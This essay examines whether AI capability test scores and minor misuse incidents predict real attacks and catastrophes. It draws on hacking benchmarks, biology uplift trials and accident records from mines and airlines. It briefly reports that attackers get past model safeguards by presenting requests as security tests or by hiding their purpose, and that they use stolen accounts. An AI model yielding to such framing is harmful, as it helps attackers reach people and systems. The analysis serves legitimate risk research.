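The correlation between scores and attacks is 0.97. But attacks rose least in the quarters when scores rose most, and the correlation between the quarterly changes is −0.98. A defender of the test could argue that attackers need a quarter to catch up, and the correlation between each change in the score and the next quarter's change in attacks is +0.98. The same twelve numbers can support the test or count against it, depending on the assumed delay, so a forecaster has to state the delay before seeing the attack data.

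In the real data, scores clearly depart from the trend only once, when they jump with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. If attacks follow scores within a month or two, they should have jumped by early summer. Zero-days averaged fewer than 10 a month through July, then reached 22 in August. Attacks may follow scores with a four-month delay, or the timing may be a coincidence, and we can't tell which from a single jump. The comparison is also complicated because most attackers never had access to Mythos Preview.

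### Attackers choose different models

AISI's best-known results concern the most capable models, but attackers also consider price and safeguards. The FBI reports that ARTEX can run on Claude, GPT and several Chinese models, and that the DeepSeek Flash family dominates on the attackers' own systems. Attackers choose these models because they are capable enough, relatively cheap, and show no obvious safeguards when someone presents the request as a security test. The Android malware PROMPTSPY, which Google described in May, relied on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, low-cost model.

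This can reverse the ranking that a validation study would look for. The models with the highest hacking scores might rank near the bottom by how often they appear in ARTEX attacks. The better conclusion from such a result would be that hacking ability matters until a model is good enough, after which price and safeguards determine which one attackers use. Researchers might instead conclude that ability has nothing to do with attacks.

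Google calls the cost of leading models and computing power one of the main barriers to attackers' use of AI, but some criminals avoid that cost by using other people's accounts. In some cases that Google's investigators handled in 2026, intruders ran up more than $100,000 a day in AI charges on a victim's account. Underground shops have sprung up to resell such access. An attacker may therefore be using a leading model while its developer thinks the user is a legitimate customer.

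Tests and attacks also differ in the software around the model. AISI runs its time-horizon tests with simple software and a strict limit on how much text the model can process, so that results stay comparable from year to year. AISI acknowledges that this setup understates what the models can do. Attackers can combine a weaker model with better tools and let it run for as long as they can afford, and nobody has tested that combination.

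Still, results for the leading models may roughly indicate when attackers will have similar abilities without safeguards. Through most of 2025, AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months between the leading models and those that anyone can download. With the same gap, a downloadable model would complete The Last Ones between October 2026 and February 2027. This is a forecast of a test result, not of attacks, but people can check whether it comes true.

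### When a warning leads to restrictions

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because it was worried about misuse. Techzine reported in May 2026 that only a limited group of testers could use it. If the restriction works, the model with the highest scores on hacking tests will be used in almost no attacks.

Suppose four models complete 8, 12, 16 and 22 steps of The Last Ones, and would lead to 20, 40, 80 and 300 intrusions if everyone could use them. The scores would rank the models perfectly by number of intrusions. Now suppose the developer of the best model restricts access to it because of its score, and only 2 intrusions follow. The rank correlation between scores and intrusions falls from 1 to −0.2. It turns negative because the developer acted on the score, even though the score correctly indicated the danger.

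A version of this mistake appeared in the debate over Mythos Preview. Skeptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on several benchmarks but had launched without a catastrophe. Epoch replies that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. On newer and harder benchmarks, the version Anthropic gave to its partners was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. The launch of GPT-5.5 was therefore weak evidence about what a public release of Mythos Preview would have done.

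Safeguards short of full restriction have a similar effect. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic now blocks some prohibited requests to its most capable models as they arrive and requires security professionals to apply for access to certain functions. A model with these safeguards may score higher than its predecessor in AISI's tests but lead to fewer attacks.

Researchers could leave restricted models out of the comparison, but warnings matter most for those models. They could also wait until a freely available model reaches the same score and count the attacks that follow. This is closer to a fair test, but the delay changes the conditions. By the time anyone can download a model as capable as Mythos Preview, the companies in Project Glasswing will have had months to fix the flaws it would have exploited.

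## What can be checked in biology, where almost no harm has been observed?

Researchers can compare hacking tests, however imperfectly, with attacks whose dates are known, but in biology they have almost no observed harm to compare test results with. Although developers report that their models know a great deal of virology, nobody appears to have publicly documented an illness or death from a biological agent made with an AI system's help. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* describes the closest known events, five cases in which Anthropic banned working scientists. The company doesn't claim that any of them intended harm.

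Fraud and computer crime produce many small cases because they are profitable and can be repeated quickly. Biological attacks bring in no money, so few people attempt them, and those who do may fail early without making anyone ill. A failed attempt to grow a pathogen may go unnoticed, whereas even an unsuccessful phishing email reaches someone's inbox. Natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents are more common, but they don't show whether AI helps attackers.

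Biology offers no intermediate outcome to compare with the test scores. Neither high-scoring nor low-scoring models have led to any known attacks, so the record of attacks can't be used even to rank them. Researchers have had to use substitutes for harm, mainly written tests and a trial in which novices did laboratory work.

### What the written tests found

The best-known written test is the 2025 Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the nonprofit SecureBio. It covers troubleshooting virology experiments and, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the latest models score between 55% and 61%. According to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's early-2025 model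 o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. Results like these influenced developers' decisions to add safeguards.

Scores from different developers may not be comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* counts 279 questions on the test and covers only the 107 without images, while Hindustan Times reports a total of 322.

A high score also shows only that a model can answer an expert's question. Novices may not know what to ask, or may not notice a wrong answer. Calvin Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of written problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the models often did better alone than the novices using them. On the virology test, novices with AI scored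 28%, about half of what the latest models score by themselves.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. The 77 people in one group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the 76 in the other had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They got a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which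 group a sample came from.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three.

The AI group did better on some parts of the work. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people start the work and get further in it, without helping more of them finish.

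The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most useful resource. Between the second week and the last, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### What the trial could have detected

Far fewer people finished than anyone had expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results.

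| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With so few successes, chance could easily hide a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

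Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that safety researchers who find "no significant difference" also ask whether the data exclude an effect large enough to matter. Here the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval excludes the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of a worrying effect, but not the forecasters' prediction that AI would slightly more than double the success rate. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would finish, but it is unclear whether they also overestimated how much AI would help.

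Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model. The model treats AI's effects on the tasks as related but not identical, so results from a task that many people completed help to estimate the effect on a task that few completed. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimates that AI makes success 1.42 times as likely. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves some caution, but a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

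That is much less than the 4.16 from the written problems. The written ratio compares correct answers and the laboratory ratio compares finished tasks, so the two aren't fully comparable. But a forecast of the laboratory result based on the written one would still have been far too high.

The trial can't show whether written tests rank models correctly, because participants could switch freely among models from three companies. Vaccaro and colleagues propose to forecast uplift from a weighted sum of a model's scores on several written tests. For three tests, the formula would be:

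U = β₁·(score 1) + β₂·(score 2) + β₃·(score 3)

Each trial supplies one value of U, so estimating the three weights takes at least three trials, and checking the formula takes more. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for a new trial every six months. Even at that pace, the first three would take a year or more. By then, the formula would partly describe models that few people still used.

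### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

One explanation for the trial's result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills such as pipetting that people acquire only through practice. If so, smarter chatbots might not help novices much. Another is that the chatbots of 2025 gave bad advice, in which case better ones could change the result.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. In the DNA assembly task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. This made it look as though most had failed at the lab work, but many had also requested wrong pieces of DNA. In their last attempts, 27 people in the AI group used a wrong combination of pieces, and four others used the wrong method. Only 29 had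 a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

The 29 may have been more careful than the rest, who might have failed even with a good plan. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know whether this is so. But choosing the pieces is done on a computer and requires no manual skill, and the chatbots often got it wrong. Bad advice therefore explains at least part of the result.

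Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, but it doesn't mean that models now plan such work reliably. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning for DNA assembly, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 27% of the tasks that required a full protocol. Given ten attempts at each, it solved 36 of the 50 at least once. Most failed plans were nearly right, with errors that an experienced biologist would have caught. A novice would still have to work out which of the ten plans were good. These results are compatible with the improvement that Rodriguez and colleagues report, because the trial used a simplified version of the task.

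*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is weak protection anyway, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the group without AI taught themselves to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult. This is evidence that the barrier is lower than people thought, but not that AI lowers it further.

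### From the laboratory to an attack

Even a perfect trial of this kind would only check whether written tests predict laboratory performance. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials. Participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project, avoid the police or turn a product into a weapon, and presumably none wanted to carry out an attack. Performance on the laboratory tasks is itself a stand-in for harm and, like a surrogate endpoint in medicine, may not predict the real outcome. A large uplift in the trial would have been a reason to worry, but the risk of an attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out and what else would stop them.

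The models were also from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available to participants only in about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate of what the best models can do.

No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have reported results. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), published before Hong and colleagues' trial, described a pilot with novices at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Hong and colleagues class it among a few laboratory studies with ten participants or fewer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) is newer and larger, but divides its participants among more groups. It compares access to a then-unreleased model with ordinary internet access, using 527 teams of non-experts across chemical, biological, radiological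 and nuclear weapons. Each of the four fields has three groups, so an even split would put about 44 teams in each group. If success is as rare as it was in Hong and colleagues' trial, groups of that size will be too small to detect even large effects.

### What two months without an attack can show

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, distinguishes two levels of ability, the first related to making existing weapons and the second to making new ones. Anthropic treats the model as having the first but not the second. Opus 5.5 scored much like an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for the second level. Anthropic thinks these weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts. It released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it already used for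 two other models.

The negative half of this judgment is harder to support. James Zhang recounts in his work on threat actors that in February 2026 Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic also warned that ruling out the next level might soon be difficult or impossible. Evaluations set only a lower bound on a model's ability, so a weakness the model shows in Anthropic's tests may disappear when someone gives it better tools.

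Biological attacks are so rare that a short period without an AI-assisted one is very weak evidence against evaluations that find models can now help people make known biological weapons. Suppose that without AI there would be one attack per decade on average. The chance of seeing none in two months would then be 98%. If AI made attacks ten times as frequent, the chance would still be 85%.

A longer period without attacks would be more informative. The chance of no attacks in five years would be 61% at the original rate and less than 1% at ten times that rate, so five years without an attack would be strong evidence against a tenfold increase. It would be weak evidence against a doubling, because the chance of no attacks would still be 37%. The absence of attacks may also show only that the safeguards work, as with the hacking models that Anthropic restricted.

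### Attackers who asked a chatbot

Some violent attackers are known to have consulted chatbots first. Las Vegas police reported that the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. According to court records, the attacker who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May also asked an AI chat program about explosives.

Neither attack was biological, but they show that people who intend violence do use chatbots, even though chatbots keep a record of their questions. But the two cases are weak evidence of uplift. A bomber who asked a chatbot might have found the same information with a search engine, and we can't tell from a list of the questions which answers made a difference.

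Comparing attackers who used chatbots with those who didn't would not settle it either. Suppose 100 people plan an attack, 50 with a chatbot and 50 without, and 20 in each group would succeed if nobody stopped them. If chat records lead police to stop 10 of those 20 in the chatbot group, only 10 chatbot users succeed, compared with 20 people in the other group. Chatbots would then seem to halve an attacker's chance of success, even though their advice made no difference.

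By contrast, the scientists whom Anthropic banned used AI for advanced biology, so the model may well have helped them, but their intent is unclear. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* describes one who was preparing a grant application, apparently for a military research body. Anthropic says the people in these cases hid the purpose of their work to get past its safeguards, but that it couldn't always distinguish weapons research from legitimate medicine. It blocked them without waiting for certainty. CBS News quotes the company as saying the cases "provide evidence of capability" but can't demonstrate that anyone would use that capability to make a weapon.

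These users were also very different from the people in the laboratory trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. If that is right, the trial measured uplift in a group that benefits relatively little. GovAI wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, and expects many of the most important trials to be substantially harder to design and run than the novice trial.

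## Do minor accidents predict disasters in other industries?

AI misuse has caused many small harms and no catastrophes, so we can't use its record to test whether small harms predict catastrophes. Mines, airlines and chemical plants have recorded both minor and deadly accidents for decades, so we can test the severity ladder assumption there. In US mines, minor accidents predicted deaths to some extent, but much less than they appear to in the raw numbers. Among US airlines, researchers found no sign of a positive link.

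### Heinrich's triangle

The accident triangle of workplace safety dates from 1931, when Herbert Heinrich published *Industrial Accident Prevention*, based on incident data from an insurance company. For every major injury he counted 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody, and arranged the three numbers in a triangle. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) identifies two claims that grew out of this work. The first is that minor accidents outnumber major ones in a stable ratio, and the second is that minor and major accidents have similar causes. Safety managers rely on the second claim when they investigate minor accidents to prevent deaths.

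Heinrich's ratio can hold even if minor and serious accidents have unrelated causes. Suppose that in one year a warehouse has 300 harmless stumbles, 29 cut hands and one forklift accident that crushes a worker's leg, which matches Heinrich's triangle exactly. Thicker gloves could prevent all 29 cuts without making the forklift any safer.

The ratio also varies widely. *Pyramid Power* (Rebbitt, 2014) reproduces British figures, published in 1994, for how many other events each industry recorded per reportable injury.

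| Industry | Reportable injuries | Other injuries | Events without injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food manufacture | 1 | 5 | 48 |
| Oil production | 1 | 4 | 126 |
| Hospital | 1 | 10 | 195 |
| Construction | 1 | 56 | 3,569 |

Construction recorded 74 times as many harmless events per reportable injury as food manufacture. Building sites may well have more close calls, but some of the gap probably comes from differences in what people thought worth writing down.

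Fred Manuele, a persistent critic of Heinrich, argues that severe injuries often happen without warning from minor ones, and that managing minor accidents reduces only minor accidents. Heinrich's original data are lost, so nobody can check them. Paul Difford replied that no research had shown Heinrich was wrong. But according to Rebbitt, Difford also rejects the idea that cutting minor injuries cuts major ones in proportion, and he questions whether all accidents share causes.

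Even without a fixed ratio of minor to deadly accidents, minor accidents would be a warning sign if workplaces that had more of them were more likely to have a deadly one later.

### Deaths in 27,446 mines

Yorio and Moore tested whether a mine's accidents predict later deaths there, using the accident reports that US mines must file with the federal government. They followed 27,446 mines, nearly half of them sand and gravel operations, from 2000 to 2012. For each mine, they counted the accidents in one year and checked whether anyone died there the next year. They found 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year.

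The reports include some events that hurt nobody, such as roof falls, fires and failures of hoisting equipment, which Yorio and Moore treated as near misses. They sorted injuries into those that disabled someone permanently, those that made the worker miss days of normal work, and milder ones that still needed more than first aid.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the odds ratio here is the number by which one more accident multiplies the odds of a death the next year. A ratio of 1 means no association. Odds and probability are almost the same for rare events, so if a mine has a 0.1% chance of a death next year, an odds ratio of 6.63 raises the chance to about 0.66%.

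| One more of these in a year | Number recorded | Odds ratio for a death next year | After controlling for hours worked and the other accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Milder reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 |
| Near miss | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Before any adjustment, every type of accident was associated with more deaths the next year, and disabling injuries had by far the strongest association. But the order isn't quite what Heinrich's theory implies, because milder injuries predicted deaths better than injuries that led to lost working days. The counts don't form a triangle either. Injuries with lost or restricted days outnumber reported near misses by more than four to one, because mines have to report only certain serious kinds of near miss.

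Yorio and Moore estimate that about 83 near misses raise the odds of a death as much as one disabling injury does. That seems too many, because odds ratios multiply. At 1.08 per near miss, 25 near misses would multiply the odds by 1.08²⁵, or about 6.8, which is already more than the 6.63 for one disabling injury.

### Big mines have more of everything

The odds ratio for disabling injuries fell from 6.63 to 1.37 after Yorio and Moore controlled for hours worked and the other types of accident. The two ratios of 1.01 are too close to 1 to distinguish from no effect.

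The main reason is exposure, the amount of activity in which an accident could happen. Suppose two mines are equally safe, but workers put in 20,000 hours a year at one and 2 million at the other. The larger mine will have about 100 times as many cut hands, broken legs and deaths. A researcher who compared the raw counts would find that cut hands predict deaths, but only because exposure drives both, which makes it a confounder. In Yorio and Moore's model, a mine with ten times the working hours of another had about 5.9 times the odds of a death.

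Their simpler comparisons show the same thing. In the year before a death, mines averaged 5.48 injuries with lost or restricted days, about ten times the average of 0.53 in years that no death followed. Per 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 people, the averages were 3.62 and 1.70, a difference of only about double. For near misses, the same adjustment shrinks the difference from nearly fifteenfold to just under sevenfold. Mine size therefore explains much of the pattern but not all of it.

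Controlling for hours could also remove some of the real link between injuries and deaths. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) treats the unadjusted and adjusted results as upper and lower bounds. For injuries with lost or restricted days and for milder ones, the lower bound is no effect, and the upper bound is a 10–19% increase in the odds of a death for each additional injury.

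Which end of that range to use depends on the question. An inspector who has time to visit only one mine, and wants the one where a death is most likely, can use the raw injury count, although hours worked might serve almost as well. Someone who wants to know whether injuries indicate a danger that the mine's size doesn't needs the adjusted figure. The second question is the relevant one for counts of AI misuse, because a widely used model will tend to have more misuse of every kind.

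### How long was the worker off?

Yorio and Moore suspected that the official categories were too crude, because an injury that keeps someone off work for one day falls in the same category as one that keeps them off for six months. So they grouped the mines by the total number of lost or restricted workdays in a year and compared each group with mines that had none.

| Lost or restricted days in the year | Odds ratio for a death next year | After controlling for hours worked |
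|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 2.55 | 0.95 |
| 17–100 | 6.30 | 1.75 |
| More than 100 | 17.34 | 2.69 |

Measured this way, the odds of a death rise steadily with severity, as Heinrich's theory implies. After the adjustment for hours, 16 days or fewer did not predict a death. However, Yorio and Moore tried various groupings and chose cut-offs where the effect seemed to change, which tends to make a pattern look cleaner than it would in new data.

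Total days depend on the number of accidents as well as their severity. The average number of days per accident is a purer measure of severity, and it gave weaker results. After adjustment for hours, mines with an average of more than 10 days had 1.64 times the odds of a death, and those with an average of 1 to 3 days were no different from mines with none.

*Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020), a second study by much the same team, covered 24,910 mines over 2006–2017, including many of the same mines and years as the first. This time, disabling injuries did not predict deaths once the model adjusted for hours worked. Injuries with lost or restricted days did (odds ratio 1.02), as did milder injuries (1.04) and near misses (1.03). Part of the change may come from the method, because the second study examined each type of accident separately. But a warning sign that appears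 or vanishes when the period shifts by a few years is unreliable. Only near misses predicted deaths in both studies after the adjustment.

Moore and colleagues conclude that reducing minor accidents and near misses in a mine should also reduce deaths, even if the causes differ, perhaps because the effort improves the whole safety culture. This may be true, but none of the mine studies tested what happened when a mine deliberately cut its minor injuries, and Yorio and colleagues caution that prediction is not causation. Cardiologists made the same leap from prediction to causation when they assumed that suppressing extra heartbeats would prevent deaths.

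### Why the airlines showed nothing

Airline records avoid the problem of size, because researchers can divide by the number of flights. At MIT, Arnold Barnett (1997), in *Up Where We Belong?*, compared major US airlines from January 1990 to March 1996. He measured passengers' risk as the probability of dying on a flight chosen at random:

Q = V / N

N is the number of flights. V is the sum of the share of passengers killed on each flight, so a crash that kills every passenger counts as 1 and a crash that kills a fifth of them counts as 0.2.

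Barnett then checked how this risk correlated with each airline's rate of less serious events. The correlations were all negative, at −0.10 for incidents, −0.29 for accidents and −0.34 for serious accidents, a category that leaves out minor events such as those at the gate. Airlines with higher rates of serious accidents had, if anything, a lower risk of death. If small events warned of large ones, the correlations should have been positive, and strongest for the most serious of the small events.

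In *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000), Barnett and Alexander Wang argue from these figures that nonfatal events don't help to measure how safe an airline currently is, because they have no positive correlation with the risk of death. The figures are a good reason not to rank airlines by their incidents, but they are much weaker evidence that no link exists, because there were so few crashes.

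The long-established national airlines had only 15 fatal accidents in 44.7 million flights between 1987 and 1996, and the correlations cover only part of that decade. If half of all flights were on airlines with many incidents, and those flights were twice as dangerous as the rest, about 10 of 15 fatal accidents would happen on them. For the link to be statistically significant by the usual standard, at least 12 would have to happen on them. That would occur only about one time in five, so researchers would usually miss a real link between incidents and fatal accidents.

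Barnett and Wang's own analysis shows how much the death rates depended on luck. USAir accounted for more than half of the losses (V) in 1987–1996, and its risk per flight was about five times that of the other national airlines. In the previous decade, its risk had been about a fifth of theirs. Even if all these airlines had been equally safe, there was an 11% chance that one of them would have had as large a share of the losses as USAir did. In the three years or so after 1996, USAir had no passenger deaths, while American Airlines, which had none on its domestic flights in 1987–1996, had a fatal accident. No measurement could have correlated strongly with death rates that varied this much by chance.

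A comparison over time is harder to attribute to luck, because it covers the whole industry. Barnett reports that by the mid-1980s, US domestic airlines had twice as many incidents and accidents per flight as in the early 1970s, but a passenger's risk of death had fallen by two-thirds. Anyone who treated small events as a warning would have wrongly expected that risk to rise. Airlines may have begun to report more problems, or better equipment and training may have stopped more problems from becoming fatal.

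Differences in reporting could also produce negative correlations between airlines, though chance seems the better explanation for Barnett's figures. An airline that encourages its pilots to admit mistakes will record more incidents, and it may learn from them and crash less. Yorio and colleagues cite several aviation studies in which more reported incidents went with fewer deaths. But an airline can overlook a minor incident far more easily than an accident that injures people or badly damages a plane. If reporting habits explained Barnett's figures, the correlation should have been most negative for incidents, but it was most negative for serious accidents.

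The number of flights isn't a complete measure of exposure to danger either. Barnett and Wang estimate the risk of death at 1 in 8 million on domestic jet flights in rich countries and about 1 in 600,000 on routes between rich and developing countries, whether the airline came from a rich country or a developing one. The route seems to have mattered more than the airline, so two airlines with the same number of flights can have very different exposure.

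### Low injury rates at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people. Low injury rates had falsely reassured the company. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated and concluded that injury rates "do not effectively predict a facility's risk for a catastrophic event" (quoted in Yorio et al.). It advised regulators not to rely on these rates when choosing which sites to inspect.

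This makes sense because most refinery injuries come from things like ladders, tools and wet floors, while an explosion requires flammable material to escape and ignite. A company can make its floors safer without reducing the risk of a leak. Yorio and colleagues add that a strict focus on minor accidents may draw effort away from the risks that kill people. Injury rates could then fall while the danger of an explosion grows.

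Still, one explosion at a site with few injuries doesn't show that injury rates are useless for predicting explosions. Suppose that half of all refineries have low injury rates and half have high ones, and that explosions are three times as likely where injury rates are high. A quarter of the explosions would still happen at refineries with low rates. Texas City shows that a low injury rate doesn't guarantee safety, but finding out whether explosions are less likely at plants with low rates would require data from many plants.

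That requires both kinds of record for the same period. *Linking OII and RMP data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2008) matched the chemical accidents that US plants reported to the Environmental Protection Agency for 1996–2000 with reports of injuries and illnesses among workers. Exposure is harder to handle here than in the mines, because injuries rise with hours worked, while chemical accidents depend more on how much dangerous material a plant holds and what it does with it. A highly automated plant might have 20 workers, hardly any injuries, and enough flammable gas to destroy the neighborhood. Dividing its chemical accidents by hours worked would make them look frequent, and dividing its injuries by the amount of gas would make them look rare.

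### The same hazard

The causes of mine accidents help explain why some small events are better warnings than others. Moore and colleagues list the ten most common causes of each type of accident from 2000 to 2012. The table shows the share of each type that some of these causes account for. A dash means that the cause is not among the ten for that type. Powered haulage covers vehicles and conveyors.

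| Cause | Deaths | Injuries with lost or restricted days | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage | 28.9% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| Machinery | 18.8% | 11.3% | – |
| Slip or fall | 9.8% | 24.7% | – |
| Roof fall | 8.8% | 3.4% | 73.2% |
| Handling material | – | 33.7% | – |

Handling material caused a third of the injuries that led to missed working days but is not among the ten leading causes of death. A mine could have dozens of these injuries without having unsafe vehicles. Most near misses, by contrast, were roof falls, and a roof fall onto an empty floor could have killed someone if it had happened a few minutes earlier. Yorio and Moore suggest that this could be why near misses remained linked to deaths when more common injuries did not.

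If their explanation is right, roof falls that hit nobody should predict deaths from roof falls but not deaths from vehicles. Moore and colleagues didn't test this because there were too few deaths from any one cause. The explanation fits the second study less well, since injuries that led to lost or restricted workdays did predict deaths there.

Bellamy's 2015 study of about 23,000 serious accidents provides better support. According to Yorio and colleagues, Bellamy found that frequent, less severe accidents can reveal the causes of severe ones, but only within the same category of hazard. For example, investigators can learn about explosions from small leaks of flammable gas, but not from falls from ladders. In *Seveso Accident Analysis and Safety Management System*, Vallerotonda, Pirone and colleagues (2016) interpret the result as evidence that workers' injuries and major industrial accidents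 are not entirely separate.

Bellamy's finding is about the causes of accidents, not their frequency. Investigators who examine 50 small leaks may discover that a certain valve keeps failing, and replacing it may prevent an explosion. But they can't tell from those 50 leaks whether to expect an explosion every ten years or every thousand. Even within one type of hazard, that depends on how often a leak grows large, reaches a spark and happens near people.

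It can also be hard to say which hazard an accident belongs to. Vallerotonda and colleagues describe a forklift driver in an Italian chemical depot who accidentally backed into drums. One drum fell and split open, and the powder inside reacted with traces of acid that the forklift's wheels had brought in from another department. The resulting explosions brought down the warehouse, which crushed a worker to death.

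An Italian method for analyzing workplace injuries classed this accident as material falling on the victim, because the collapsing building caused the death. The method also listed the incompatible chemicals as a cause, but a researcher who sorted accidents only by type would have grouped it with accidents involving falling boxes and looked for warnings in the wrong records. The useful warnings would have been earlier occasions when a forklift knocked over a drum or someone found acid on the warehouse floor, even if no one was injured.

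### Deaths are harder to hide than injuries

Comparisons between places can be misleading even when the hazard is the same. Rebbitt cites a 2013 study by Mendeloff and Burns, who found that US states with low rates of nonfatal construction injuries tended to have high death rates. This pattern is more likely to reflect underreporting than a real tendency for sites with fewer injuries to have more deaths, because employers can leave an injury out of the records much more easily than a death.

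Suppose state A has 3,000 injuries per 100,000 construction workers and employers report 80% of them, while state B has 5,000 and employers report 30%. The official rates are 2,400 in A and 1,500 in B. If B also has more deaths, the records will show fewer injuries in the state with more deaths, even though B has more of both.

Secrecy could also be dangerous in itself. Yorio and colleagues describe the theory that pressure to show low injury numbers leads people to conceal problems, which then build up until someone dies. If so, a suspiciously low count would be a warning sign. Better records would fix a mere undercount, but they would not be enough to change a workplace where people are afraid to speak up.

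Large accidents can also change how people report small ones. In the mines that Yorio and colleagues studied, reports of near misses were 67% higher in the year after a death, while injuries showed no clear change. If the mines had become more dangerous, injuries should probably have risen too. It seems more likely that workers and managers, shaken by the death, started reporting roof falls they would previously have ignored. A rise in reported near misses therefore doesn't show, by itself, whether danger or attention has increased.

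### Where the link held

Of these records, those of near misses in mines give the strongest support for the severity ladder assumption, but conditions were unusually favorable. Most of the near misses involved a hazard that also kills miners, and often little more than chance determined whether an event was harmless or fatal. The law specified which events mines had to report, and hours worked were on record for every mine. The two mining studies also covered hundreds of fatal accidents, compared with 15 for the airlines.

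Other small accidents met only some of these conditions. Injuries from handling material were common, and researchers could adjust for hours worked, but these injuries came from a different hazard than most deaths. Serious airline accidents were similar to fatal crashes, and researchers knew the number of flights, but there were too few crashes to detect a moderate link between the two.

Even under favorable conditions, near misses predicted deaths only weakly. At odds ratios of 1.02 to 1.03 per near miss, a mine would need between 24 and 35 more near misses in a year to double its odds of a death. Most mines never have that many, so the count is more useful for comparing large groups of mines than for warning any single one.

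The mine studies also mostly measured accidents much smaller than a catastrophe. Nearly nine in ten of the fatal accidents in the first study killed one person. The 2010 disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine killed 29, but both studies counted it as one fatal event, the same as an accident that killed one driver. This was the right choice, because one disaster would otherwise have dominated the results. But it means the studies found a link between near misses and ordinary fatal accidents, which may not extend to disasters because those may require several safeguards to fail at once. Industries with almost no disasters to count have had to study how close their small events came to becoming one. The US nuclear regulator does this in a program covered in a National Academies volume on accident precursors.

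## Do small AI-assisted harms and catastrophes share causes?

Near misses in mines seem to have predicted deaths because both involved the same hazard. Attackers, however, choose their targets and how much damage to attempt, so the second link in AI misuse depends on whether the people and methods behind small attacks could also produce a catastrophe.

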